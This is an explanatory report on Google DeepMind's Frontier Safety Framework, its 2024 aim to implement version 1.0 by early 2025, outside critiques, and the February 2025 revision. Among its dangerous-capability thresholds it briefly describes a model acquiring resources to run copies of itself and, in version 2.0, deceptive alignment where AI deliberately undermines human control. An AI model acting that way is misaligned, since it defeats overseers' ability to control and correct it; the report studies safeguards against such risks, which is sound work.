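# Google DeepMind's 2024 target to implement its Frontier Safety Framework by early 2025

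## What did Google DeepMind say it would do by early 2025?

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of procedures that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote to detect and contain dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. The company published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024. The framework covers abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company thought no model at the time had them. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), three of the people who led the work, announced the framework in a blog post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, and wrote, "We aim to have this initial framework fully implemented by early 2025."

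The 2025 target applied only to the "initial" framework, version 1.0, which the company aimed to have working within about nine months. Google has kept revising the framework since then, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported another round of changes in September 2026.

### Why AI companies began to write such documents

METR (then called ARC Evals), a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in September 2023, about eight months before Google's version. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is the founding text. Under such a policy, a developer states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would have to stop until it had better ones.

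METR gave the example of a model that could walk an untrained person through building a bioweapon. Its developer would need safeguards that reliably kept users from getting that help, and security good enough to keep thieves from taking the model. The developer should not deploy the model, even inside the company, without the safeguards, or develop further models with the same ability without the security.

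Part of the appeal was that people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe and people who thought that worry premature could both accept a rule that stops development only when tests find a danger, so long as the tests work. METR said voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the policy's "commitment to pause" as perhaps its most notable feature. The British government soon took up the idea. Six companies, including DeepMind, published their safety policies on 27 October 2023 at the request of the Technology Secretary, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government released its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the same day. One of the practices it outlined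 was "responsible capability scaling", which it said includes "committing to specific mitigations" at each danger threshold. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of 2023.

Google cited all of these in a footnote to version 1.0, so by May 2024 it had several examples to follow, some of them worded as commitments. Where its own text is softer, Google presumably chose the softer wording.

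### The three parts of the framework

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To identify them, the company's researchers traced the main ways a model could cause harm in each field of risk and asked what minimum ability it would need to play a role in that harm. They identified seven CCLs in four fields: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research. For instance, a model reaches the autonomy CCL if it can acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. It reaches one of the two cybersecurity CCLs if it enables an amateur to carry out the kind of attack that disrupts critical national infrastructure.

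The next part is testing. An early warning evaluation is a test meant to show that a model is approaching a CCL before it gets there. The "before" matters because the company tests at intervals, and a model might improve past a CCL between one round and the next. The company therefore planned to set the alert threshold, the score that triggers a response, some way below the CCL. The gap between them is the safety buffer, and it has to be wide enough to cover whatever progress a model could make before the next round. (Version 1.0 calls reaching the alert threshold a "pass", which is a little confusing, since a model that passes has set off an alarm.)

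The framework also includes protections, which the company calls mitigations. Security mitigations keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights may be able to remove safeguards the developer trained in. Deployment mitigations keep users of a released model from misusing a dangerous ability, for example by training the model to refuse or by filtering requests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company is supposed to draw up a response plan and decide which protections to apply. Google described graded levels of both kinds of mitigation but mostly did not specify which level would apply to which CCL.

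### The wording of the target

The company put the target in writing in two places on 17 May 2024, and a news report added another version the same day.

- Dragan and colleagues, in the blog post: "fully implemented by early 2025".
- Google, in the framework document: "implemented by early 2025", once in the introduction and again under the heading "Future work". Both times the sentence goes on to anticipate that this "should be well before these risks materialize".
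- Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, a report for the news site Semafor: the company "plans to start implementing its auditing tools by 2025".

The company's two wordings differ by one word, "fully", which appears in the blog post but not in the document. Staff can be following a procedure, and in that sense have implemented it, while parts of it are still unfinished. The document's wording might allow for that, but the blog post's requires all three parts of the framework, including the protections, to be working.

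Semafor reported a much weaker target. It wrote about starting, whereas the company wrote about having finished. It mentioned only the "auditing tools", which must mean the evaluations, and left out the protections. A single round of testing in late 2024 would have met this target. The company had a good claim to have met it already, since it had published results of dangerous-capability tests on its Gemini 1.5 model before the framework came out. Albergotti, who had an exclusive statement from the company, also remarked that the paper gave little detail on how the company would conduct the evaluations. But his line about 2025 is a paraphrase, and where it conflicts with the company's published words, the published words should count. Still, it is telling that an informed reporter understood the target to be so modest.

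Nobody defined "early 2025" either. The end of March seems a natural limit, but the company never named a month.

The clause about risks materializing is a forecast and doesn't change the target date, but it does indicate the date's purpose. The company wanted the framework in place before any model came near a CCL. If models had improved slowly, a delay until the summer of 2025 would have missed the target but done little harm. If a model had neared a CCL in the autumn of 2024, the company could have met its target and still implemented the framework too late.

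### How binding was it?

On the wording alone, the target was not a very firm commitment. To "aim" at a date is to report an intention, and a company that misses it has not broken a promise. Google also called the framework "exploratory", expected it to "evolve substantially", and wrote that it was "piloting" this first version. Piloting makes the target harder to check, because a company can try out a procedure on real models for a long time. An outsider would need some way to tell when the trial had ended and ordinary practice had begun.

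Version 1.0 has no test of completion, such as a list of evaluations that had to exist or security work that had to be finished. The company promised to publish "substantive revisions as appropriate" to the text, but it did not promise to report on progress or announce when the job was done. On paper, nobody in particular was responsible for putting the framework into effect by early 2025. The acknowledgements credit eight developers working under seven leaders, including Demis Hassabis, the head of the company. Dragan and colleagues gave the Frontier Safety Team the job of advancing the science and refining the framework.

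METR had asked for more in 2023. Its list of what a good policy needs includes accountability, meaning that a developer should explain how it ensures it keeps its commitments and how key outsiders could verify this or notice a failure. Google wrote only that it was "exploring" when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" and how to involve independent third parties.

In May 2024, no law required Google to implement its framework. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), now requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework of this kind.

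Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety plans, published a review the next day titled *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). He complained that the framework contained no commitments, and pointed out that the document often uses the word "aim" but never uses "commit". He is right about the document, though the blog post does use "commit" when discussing Google's older AI Principles. He noted that even the testing schedule was only an aim, and that the company had not undertaken to publish test results or to announce when a model reached a threshold. He wondered whether it had rushed the document out ahead of the AI summit in Seoul the following week, and wrote that he had heard the safety team had better and more detailed plans. That part is hearsay, and he presented it as a guess. He did find the plans for testing reasonable.

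His more damaging point for the 2025 target is that the framework was too imprecise for anyone to commit to. The company could have promised to run the tests on schedule, but it could hardly have promised to apply the right protections, because it had not said which protections should follow from which results. Without that detail, even a sincere aim to implement the framework would be impossible to check.

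Rohin Shah, one of the eight developers, replied underneath. He wrote that the company preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix its problems, because the science was at an early stage and best practice would have to change. It was running the tests anyway. He was also glad that Google's leadership took commitments seriously enough to think carefully about which ones to make. Later that year, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) conceded in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the critics had described the framework accurately. "What we care about is whether the work is actually done", they wrote, and they named the link between CCLs and protections as a key focus of the pilot.

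This is a decent reason for not fixing thresholds and protections in advance. METR itself had warned that the science of such tests was very new, and a firm commitment to a bad test might be worse than a loose commitment to improve it. But it is a poor reason for not promising a progress report, because a company can commit to reporting in spring 2025 what it has and hasn't put in place, however unsettled the science is. And if the standard is whether the work gets done, people outside the company need some way to see it.

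In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a newsletter on AI, took a middle position. He agreed with Stein-Perlman's verdict and complained that the company had levels of mitigation but no plans for using them. But he thought any framework was far better than none, because outsiders can criticize a plan once they can read it. He also noted that Anthropic's policy, though more firmly worded, still lacked definitions of its later danger levels. Mowshowitz was, if anything, too generous in reading version 1.0 as a promise to halt development and deployment if a model became too capable for its protections. Google had written that it would put them on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, and the second option gives the company considerable leeway.

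### The deadline from Seoul

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google published version 1.0, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The announcement came on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among the companies. These commitments were also voluntary, but they were firmer because they had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

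According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), such a framework should set out the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, how the company plans to keep risks below them, and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company should not develop or deploy the model at all.

Google's target for early 2025 was to implement its safety framework, whereas the Seoul commitment due then was to publish one. Google had arguably met that commitment before signing it, because the UK Government asked for new frameworks only from companies that "have not done so already". A minor objection is that a CCL marks a "heightened" risk, while Seoul asked for an intolerable one. Version 2.0, which Google published on 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, could count towards the Seoul commitment, but its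 publication didn't show that anyone had put version 1.0 into practice.

In Seoul, the companies also agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to keeping the commitments. According to the text in AGORA, they agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" as well, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Neither undertaking has its own date, and both concern the Seoul commitments without naming version 1.0. But the framework was Google's main way of keeping those commitments, so within a week of setting its target, the company had agreed in general terms to the kind of openness about implementation that version 1.0 had left out.

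## What would full implementation have required?

Google never defined "implemented", but version 1.0 of the framework is detailed enough to infer a definition. Google wrote that it would do, or was aiming to do, six things. The criteria for finishing each one are inferred from the text.

1. Early warning evaluations: for each of the seven CCLs, the company has a test and a written alert threshold.
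2. A testing schedule: the company tests its frontier models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.
3. A safety buffer: every alert threshold lies at least that far below its CCL.
4. Response plans: when a model reaches an alert threshold, particular people know that they have to write a plan, and what should go into it.
5. Protections: the company can apply whichever of the five security levels and four deployment levels the plan calls for.
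6. A way to stop: somebody has the authority to put deployment or development on hold.

### Tests for seven CCLs

These are the seven levels of ability that the tests had to cover:

- Autonomy level 1: the model can obtain the means to run extra copies of itself.
- Bio amateur enablement level 1: it significantly helps a non-expert to develop a known biological threat.
- Bio expert enablement level 1: it significantly helps an expert, meaning someone with a PhD or more, to develop a new threat that could cause a very severe incident.
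- Cyber autonomy level 1: it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with weak security.
- Cyber enablement level 1: it enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks.
- Machine learning R&D level 1: it could significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.
- Machine learning R&D level 2: it could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

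Google might have needed fewer than seven separate tests, because the two machine learning levels concern the same kind of ability and one set of tasks with two alert thresholds might do for both. But each CCL needs some pass condition, and Google gave no example of one. Stein-Perlman complained that the document had nothing on how the company would make the CCLs, or the warning signs for them, measurable. This is hard because nobody can test directly whether a model would triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Evaluators have to pick smaller tasks and decide what score on them suggests that the CCL is near.

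In a footnote, Google counts as a model's capabilities anything it could do after "reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". Fine-tuning is further training, and scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools or work through many steps. Testing only the ordinary chatbot therefore isn't enough. METR explained in its August 2024 comparison of safety frameworks that a developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, but somebody may later find a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. Google listed better methods of drawing out hidden abilities under "Future work", so it evidently didn't consider this part finished in May 2024.

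Dragan and colleagues wrote in the blog post that the Frontier Safety Team had already built a suite of tests, focused on models acting as autonomous agents, and had tried it on the company's best models. The team had also explored ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. Early warning evaluations need such estimates, but Dragan and colleagues described the work as something that "could form a future 'early warning system'". One would have to check the company's published results to know whether it had tests for all seven CCLs by early 2025.

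### The testing interval

Effective compute is a single measure of a model's progress that combines computing power, model size, the amount of training data and better algorithms. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The fine-tuning rule covers improvements that a developer makes without training a bigger model. Stein-Perlman objected that the company had not mentioned testing models after release, when users and developers keep finding better ways to prompt them. Rohin Shah replied that the three-month rule was meant to cover this too, and blamed poor wording.

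The growth rate of effective compute determines which of the two rules would have triggered a test first. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, it grows sixfold in ln 6 / ln g years. Suppose that each year computing power grows fourfold and better methods make each unit three times as productive. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a sixfold increase takes ln 6 / ln 12 = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. At that rate, the three-month rule would have triggered two tests before the sixfold rule triggered one.

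Current estimates of growth are higher. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that developers have increased the computing power they use to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Progress in algorithms and data is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this progress cuts the computing power needed for a given ability tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

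Fivefold growth multiplied by tenfold growth gives a fiftyfold increase in effective compute a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about 5.5 months. Across the interval given for software, it takes between 3.9 and 9.3 months, so the three-month rule still comes first in every case. The sixfold rule would come as early only if effective compute grew by 6 to the fourth power, or nearly 1,300-fold, in a year.

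METR's comparison also gives the testing intervals that two rivals had set for themselves. Anthropic was to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and OpenAI whenever effective compute more than doubled. The table shows how many months each increase would take.

| Growth in effective compute | Google (6x) | Anthropic (4x) | OpenAI (2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 9.3 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
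| 12-fold a year | 8.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 50-fold a year | 5.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 250-fold a year | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Google's multiple was the loosest of the three, but the quarterly rule makes this matter less than it seems. The growth figures also cover the whole field, and Epoch AI's number for software includes gains from fine-tuning, which Google counted separately. By Google's definition, growth was probably slower, and the sixfold rule was even less likely to apply first.

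These calculations assume smooth growth, but a company's models improve in jumps. If Google had trained a new model with ten times the effective compute of the last one, it would have passed the sixfold mark about 60% of the way through training, perhaps only weeks after the last quarterly test. The sixfold rule would then matter a great deal, because it would call for a test during the training run. Anthropic's policy explicitly required such a test, while Google's text left this open.

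By early 2025, then, a working schedule would have meant a test about every three months, with extra ones during big training runs. A single round of testing could not have shown that the schedule was running, since it takes at least two rounds to make an interval. (In version 2.0, Google replaced both numbers with the word "regularly".)

### How much warning does the buffer give?

Google set the size of the safety buffer in a footnote. It wanted to be confident that a model would trigger a warning before the model was within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL.

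If a CCL lies at 600 units of effective compute, the alert threshold can be no higher than 100. A model tested at 99 units doesn't trigger the alert. If the next test comes only after a sixfold increase, the model triggers the alert at 594 units, when it has almost reached the CCL. The smallest buffer that satisfies the text therefore guarantees a warning but leaves almost no time to act on it.

Quarterly testing would give the company more time. With fiftyfold growth a year, the model would be at about 263 units three months later, leaving roughly two and a half months before it reached the CCL. With 12-fold growth, the company would have more than five and a half months. Progress from fine-tuning would leave no such margin, because the buffer and the testing interval are both three months. The company could have created one by testing more often or lowering the alert threshold, and nothing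 in the text prevented either.

To finish this item, the company also had to forecast how ability grows with effective compute. Without a forecast, it could not set an alert threshold a sixfold increase in effective compute below the CCL. In May 2024, Google still listed forecasting the arrival of CCLs as future work. A rough forecast with a generous margin might have been enough, but the company needed some reasoning behind the threshold, even if it ran the test on time.

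### Response plans and the power to stop

Google wrote that it would base a response plan on an analysis of the CCL and the test results, and would consider the setting in which it meant to release the model. Dragan and colleagues added that the plan should weigh the overall benefits against the risks. Neither text specified a deadline or who would write or approve the plan. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) assigned approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council. Full implementation of this item would have required some arrangement of that kind, although the company could have had one in 2024 without publishing it.

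Implementation also had to extend beyond Google DeepMind. Shah and colleagues pointed out that the framework applies to all of Google, which builds frontier models into many products, whereas a smaller rival might have one chatbot and one service for programmers. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's review expected compliance to be difficult once several teams and dozens of research projects were fine-tuning models just below a CCL.

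The clause about putting deployment or development on hold covers a model that reaches an alert threshold before the right protections are ready. Its purpose was to keep any model from reaching a CCL without appropriate security, and to keep any model that had reached one from being released without appropriate deployment mitigations. Security therefore comes first. A thief can take a model that the company has never released, so the weights need protection as soon as the dangerous ability exists. Protections against misuse by customers can wait until there are customers. (Shah confirmed that "deployment" meant release outside the company unless the text said otherwise.)

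A company can't easily demonstrate its power to stop until it uses it, but it can prepare to stop. In the policy that METR excerpted, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. Google made no such commitment in version 1.0 of its framework.

### The levels of protection

The five security levels set how hard it should be to steal a model's weights. Google matched four of them to a scale from RAND, an American research organization. The scale runs from L1 to L5, with higher levels meant to withstand more capable attackers.

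| Level | What it involves | RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication, basic access control, secure software standards and red-team tests (staged attacks that look for weaknesses) | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models; separation of models in development from those in production; locked-down storage; a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge | About L3 |
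| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw weights alone, except for a business need | About L3 to L4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers reach models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging | About L4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Humans generally cannot reach the weights at all, even acting together; specialized chips and dedicated hardware for training and running valuable models | About L5 |

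(AGORA's plain-text copy of Google DeepMind (2024) has "RAND L3.5" for Level 1. The 5 is a stray footnote number, and the level is L3.)

Stein-Perlman was disappointed to find "status quo" at the bottom of the scale, since he had assumed that Google was already at about Level 2 or 3. Shah replied that the company had left out many of RAND's measures because it already took them. He named two from RAND's third level, though he said he didn't know all the details: a programme against insider threats and advanced red-teaming. So Google was probably somewhat above Level 0 at the start, but no outsider could say by how much. Level 4, at the top of the scale, involves new hardware as well as new rules.

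The four deployment levels concern what people can get out of a model the company has released. Level 0 is again the status quo, with safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse. At Level 1, the company aims the usual industry safeguards at the particular dangerous ability. These safeguards are fine-tuning, filtering, misuse detection and procedures for responding to misuse, and red teams attack them periodically.

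Level 2 is much more demanding. The company first writes a safety case, an argument that others can assess, and uses it to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be to keep the number of incidents below a limit fixed in advance. It releases the model only after demonstrating, with a red team, that the safeguards meet the target. Level 2 also requires Security Level 2 and some protection against misuse inside the company, such as automatic monitoring of large internal deployments.

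It is fairer to judge full implementation by whether Google could apply the levels its CCLs call for than by whether it could apply every level in the document. Every level would include Level 3, which requires high confidence that nobody can access the dangerous capability, together with tight limits on internal use. Google stated that the technical options for this were "currently an open research problem". The early 2025 target would therefore have depended on a research breakthrough, which Google is very unlikely to have intended. Version 1.0 does not specify which levels the CCLs call for.

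### Duties that might never fall due

The first three items on the checklist apply however weak Google's models are. The company must have the tests, run them on schedule and keep the buffer. Under the other three, it has to write a response plan only when a model reaches an alert threshold, and it has to strengthen security or delay a release only if the plan or the hold clause requires it. So Google could have implemented the framework completely without ever applying a mitigation under it.

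Google DeepMind hoped to have the framework fully in place well before the risks materialized, so it seems to have expected that heightened security might not be needed by early 2025. An outsider who saw no sign of heightened security then could not tell whether the company had implemented the framework, because a company that had prepared nothing would have looked the same.

The text is slightly inconsistent about when protections are due. Google wrote that it would apply mitigations to models that reach the alert threshold, but the hold clause requires security only by the time a model reaches the CCL, which may be months later. The two passages can be reconciled if Google was to start work at the alert threshold and finish by the CCL. That would also explain why the company wanted a buffer.

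### Can anyone implement a framework with a missing piece?

Google planned to consider several more risks in future versions of the framework, including misaligned AI (systems that act against the people in charge of them) and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. It had not settled what role outside parties would play, so there was nothing to implement on that point. OpenAI, by contrast, had written that independent third parties would audit its test results. The biggest omission was a mapping from CCLs to mitigation levels. The numbering does not supply one, since a "level 1" CCL has no connection with Level 1 security.

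The argument that nobody could fully implement such a framework rests on its purpose, which is to plan ahead. Google itself listed preparing mitigation plans "in advance" among the core components of the approach it was following. If a model triggers a warning before anyone has decided what protection it needs, people have to work that out then, perhaps under commercial pressure to release the model. The hold clause also depends on that decision. It applies when "mitigations at appropriate levels" are not ready, so nobody can tell whether it applies until someone has settled which levels are appropriate.

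The best reply is that Google promised a procedure, and a company can follow a procedure without knowing the outcome in advance. Under version 1.0, the people who write the response plan choose the protections after seeing the test results, and they may well choose better than a committee could have a year earlier. Google called the deployment measures illustrative and expected to tailor them to each use. It also listed the mapping among issues for "future versions of the Framework", while the 2025 target covered only "this initial framework", so on a literal reading the target never included the mapping.

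The literal reading is right about the wording, and the reply works well for deployment mitigations, because a company can adjust filters and retrain a model fairly quickly, and can delay a release in the meantime. Google deliberately kept those mitigations procedural in version 2.0. The reply is much weaker for security. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's blog post announcing version 2.0, says that building the kind of security the company might need "will take time". Two and a half months of warning may not be enough to move every developer to a hardened workstation, let alone to install new chips, so the company has to choose its security level long before the warning comes.

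Version 2.0 supplied the missing mapping, which gives an idea of what the earlier version would have required. Google recommended security at about RAND's second level for the CCLs that replaced amateur bioweapons help and the two cyber levels. It dropped the autonomy CCL as a misuse risk but noted that the second level would have been adequate there too. That is below the RAND equivalent of Level 1 in version 1.0. Google recommended more only for the machine learning CCLs, at about RAND's third and fourth levels, and did not recommend the fifth for any CCL. The comparison is loose, because Google had redrawn the CCLs and was now using RAND's general principles rather than its specific measures. Still, it suggests that most of the security work was less demanding than the five-level table implies.

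For deployment, by contrast, Google applied the Deployment Level 2 process, with its safety case and review before release, to every misuse CCL. Later versions still map CCLs to mitigations. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version, gives a mitigation approach and recommended security levels for each CCL.

### Three readings of "implemented"

The checklist supports three different standards, and the verdict on the 2025 target may depend on which one a reader applies.

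- Procedures adopted: the company tests its frontier models on the schedule, has a settled way to write and approve response plans, and has given someone the power to stop.
- Tests covering every CCL: each of the seven CCLs has an early warning evaluation, with an alert threshold low enough to leave the safety buffer.
- Protections ready for use: the company has decided which security and deployment levels each CCL calls for, and can apply them before they fall due.

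Google could have satisfied the first reading with incomplete tests, for instance by running cyber tests every quarter while still working out how to measure models' help with bioweapons. This reading best suits a company "piloting" a framework. The second reading follows from the plain statement that the company would develop tests to detect when models approach CCLs, and it is hard to see how a framework could count as implemented if a model could reach one of its CCLs undetected. "Implemented", as used in the framework document, seems to require satisfying at least these two readings.

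To be "fully implemented", as the blog post put it, the framework also needs the third. The missing mapping matters most here, because the company can't be ready to apply the right protections before deciding what they are. If it decided only when it published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, it had about eight weeks until the end of March to make sure it could deliver them. It may have decided internally months earlier, since Shah and colleagues had described the mapping as a priority in 2024.

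## What did the February 2025 revision say about implementation?

On 4 February 2025, well within the target period, Google DeepMind published the closest it came to a statement that implementation was complete. In the blog post announcing version 2.0 of the framework, it wrote, "We have also implemented the Framework in our safety and governance processes". It was referring to how it evaluates its most advanced models, and gave Gemini 2.0, then its newest model family, as an example.

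"The Framework" here must mean version 1.0, because the paragraph starts with the first version, lists what the company had done "since then", and only afterwards introduces the update.

### What the sentence claims

The sentence amounts to a claim that Google DeepMind met the target in the framework document ("implemented") with about eight weeks to spare. It falls short of the target in the May 2024 blog post ("fully implemented") because it leaves out the word "fully".

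Google DeepMind mentioned neither the target nor its date. If it believed it had fully implemented the framework on time, it could easily have said so, and this would have reflected well on it. It made a weaker statement instead, which is mild evidence that some of the work was unfinished. But the company may not have thought it needed to report back on the target, since it had not promised a report in version 1.0.

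Of the three readings of "implemented", the sentence best supports the first, that the company has adopted the procedures, because it refers to processes for evaluating models. It gives no real support to the second, that every CCL has a test, because a company with tests for only four of the seven CCLs could truthfully have written it. The third, that the protections are ready for use, has the least support, because protecting a model's weights from theft is not part of evaluating the model. Even the first reading is only partly supported, because Google DeepMind did not say whether it had kept to the testing schedule, whether it had a settled way to approve response plans, or who could stop a release.

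*Responsible AI*, posted on Google's main blog the same day, contains the same sentence but adds "Google DeepMind", so that it reads "our Google DeepMind safety and governance processes". The added words may be there only because "our" on that blog would otherwise mean all of Google. Still, the framework applies to all of Google, and neither post claims that all of Google had implemented it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall that their team did much of the relevant work when version 1.0 came out, and that the work has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". They don't say how far it had spread by February 2025.

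The framework document published that day contains no such statement. In version 2.0, Google wrote that it "will define" its early warning evaluations, the same future tense it had used in May 2024. Despite this wording, the tests probably existed by the day the company said it had implemented the framework, since it had been publishing results of dangerous-capability tests since before version 1.0. Google probably carried the old sentence over, or meant the tests for the new CCLs. It switched to the present tense in version 3.0, in September 2025.

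### What version 2.0 changed

These are the changes that affect what would count as implementing the framework.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Date for implementation | Early 2025 | None |
| Testing | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly", plus any leading model that might show an exceptional jump in ability |
| Safety buffer | At least a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning | No size given |
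| CCLs | Seven, all for misuse | Five for misuse, two for deceptive alignment (AI systems deliberately undermining human control) |
| If protections are not ready | Google "would" pause or add other protocols | The response plan "may" include a pause |
| Deployment mitigations | Four levels, not matched to CCLs | One process, built on a safety case, for every misuse CCL |
| Security mitigations | Five levels, not matched to CCLs | A recommended level for each misuse CCL |
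| Review of implementation | Nobody named | Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, "periodically" |

The new testing rule is much harder to break. Under version 1.0, an outsider with the dates of Google's tests could have found a missed quarter. The new rule is to test "regularly", which a company fails to do only if it more or less stops testing.

Google gave no reason for dropping the numbers, but there is a plausible technical one. In an interview for Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, said new evaluations and mitigations were needed because AI had changed. Developers had learned to make models more capable by having them do more computation while answering a question, and AI agents were on the way. Effective compute mainly measures what goes into building a model, so these gains might not have triggered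 the sixfold rule. That doesn't explain why Google also dropped the three-month rule, since quarterly tests would still have caught them.

The changes to the CCLs reduced the number of tests that version 1.0 had called for. Google removed autonomy, explaining in a footnote that the section on deceptive alignment now covered most of the advanced risk and that the misuse risk needed no heightened deployment mitigations. After the revision, a missing autonomy test no longer counted as a gap. Google may already have done some of this testing, however. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, lists self-proliferation, a closely related ability, among the risks Google had tested for in Gemini 1.5 Pro.

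Google also removed, without explanation, a CCL from version 1.0 for models that help experts develop new biological threats. Version 2.0 expanded the biological category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its only CCL there concerns help for "a low-resourced actor". A test of whether a model helps people with doctorates invent something new is presumably among the hardest to build, so removing that CCL made the second reading considerably easier to satisfy.

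The other five CCLs have recognizable successors, but Google redefined them. Its example for the lower machine learning level changed from tripling the pace of algorithmic progress to doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. Staff who had written an alert threshold for the old level would have had to check whether it still suited the new one.

For deployment, the safety case makes version 2.0 stricter for most CCLs, but the new process is looser than the old Deployment Level 2 in two respects. The company no longer has to demonstrate that its safeguards meet a preset target. Instead, a corporate governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. That decision also has to come only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A limited or experimental release could go ahead without it. (In version 3.0,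 Google extended the requirement to all external deployments.)

The security levels filled the biggest gap in version 1.0, but Google presented them as recommendations to the whole industry. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition is reasonable for security, because society gains little from Google's expensive security measures if thieves can easily steal an equally capable model from a rival. But the condition covers all "the protocols described in this Framework", including the tests, and testing one's own models is useful whatever rivals do.

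The condition also makes "implemented" harder to define. Under version 2.0, Google could decline to adopt a protocol because its rivals had not, and still comply with the framework. Version 1.0 had no such exception. Google kept the argument in version 3.0 but removed the sentence about its own adoption, so the exception lasted less than eight months.

Periodic review by the AGI Safety Council is the only change that added a check on implementation. The council is internal, and Google set no timetable for its reviews and did not promise to publish them. The revision treated implementation as ongoing work to monitor, whereas in May 2024 it had been a goal to achieve by a set date. That may be a more realistic view of how a large company follows its own rules, but it leaves no point at which Google would have to announce that it had finished.

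### A product of the pilot, or a new yardstick?

Google DeepMind said that it had implemented the framework and was publishing the update "as a result of this work", which also included discussions with outside experts.

The text of version 1.0 supports this account. Dragan and colleagues had expected the framework to evolve "as we learn from its implementation", and several items on Google's list of future work, including the mapping from CCLs to mitigations, appeared in version 2.0. The account also explains why parts of the revision are stricter. A company that only wanted an easier standard is unlikely to have required a safety case for every misuse CCL. Version 2.0 also no longer has the word "piloting", as one would expect if the pilot had ended, although Google never announced that it had.

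This account doesn't explain what the pilot taught the company about testing. Version 1.0 was in force for 263 days, long enough for two complete three-month intervals and most of a third. If the company had found that it couldn't measure a sixfold increase reliably, or that quarterly tests wasted effort, it could have said so in a sentence. It used footnotes to explain the autonomy CCL and the deployment levels, but not the testing schedule, the size of the buffer, the weaker wording on pauses or the missing target. It also dropped its stated intention to forecast when models would reach the CCLs.

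The unexplained changes are mostly to provisions that an outsider would have used to check implementation. This is the best evidence for a less friendly interpretation, that Google replaced the standard just as the deadline arrived so that nobody ever measured it against version 1.0. Google neither withdrew the target nor declared it met, but left it out of the new document, published on 4 February. After that, its staff had little reason to finish anything in version 1.0 that had no place in version 2.0, so the time for completing the original framework effectively ended that day.

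This interpretation doesn't easily explain the stricter parts of the revision. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework was days away, and a revision prepared for it would have fallen in early 2025 whatever the state of implementation. Google also listed version 1.0 in the new document and linked to it, which would be odd if it were trying to get rid of an awkward standard.

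Google kept removing numbers after the deadline had passed. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI companies' safety frameworks, records that a CCL definition lost its quantitative anchor between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 3.0 no longer mentions, for instance, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. No implementation target was due when version 3.0 came out that September, so Google probably had a more general reason for preferring looser wording than a wish to escape the early 2025 target.

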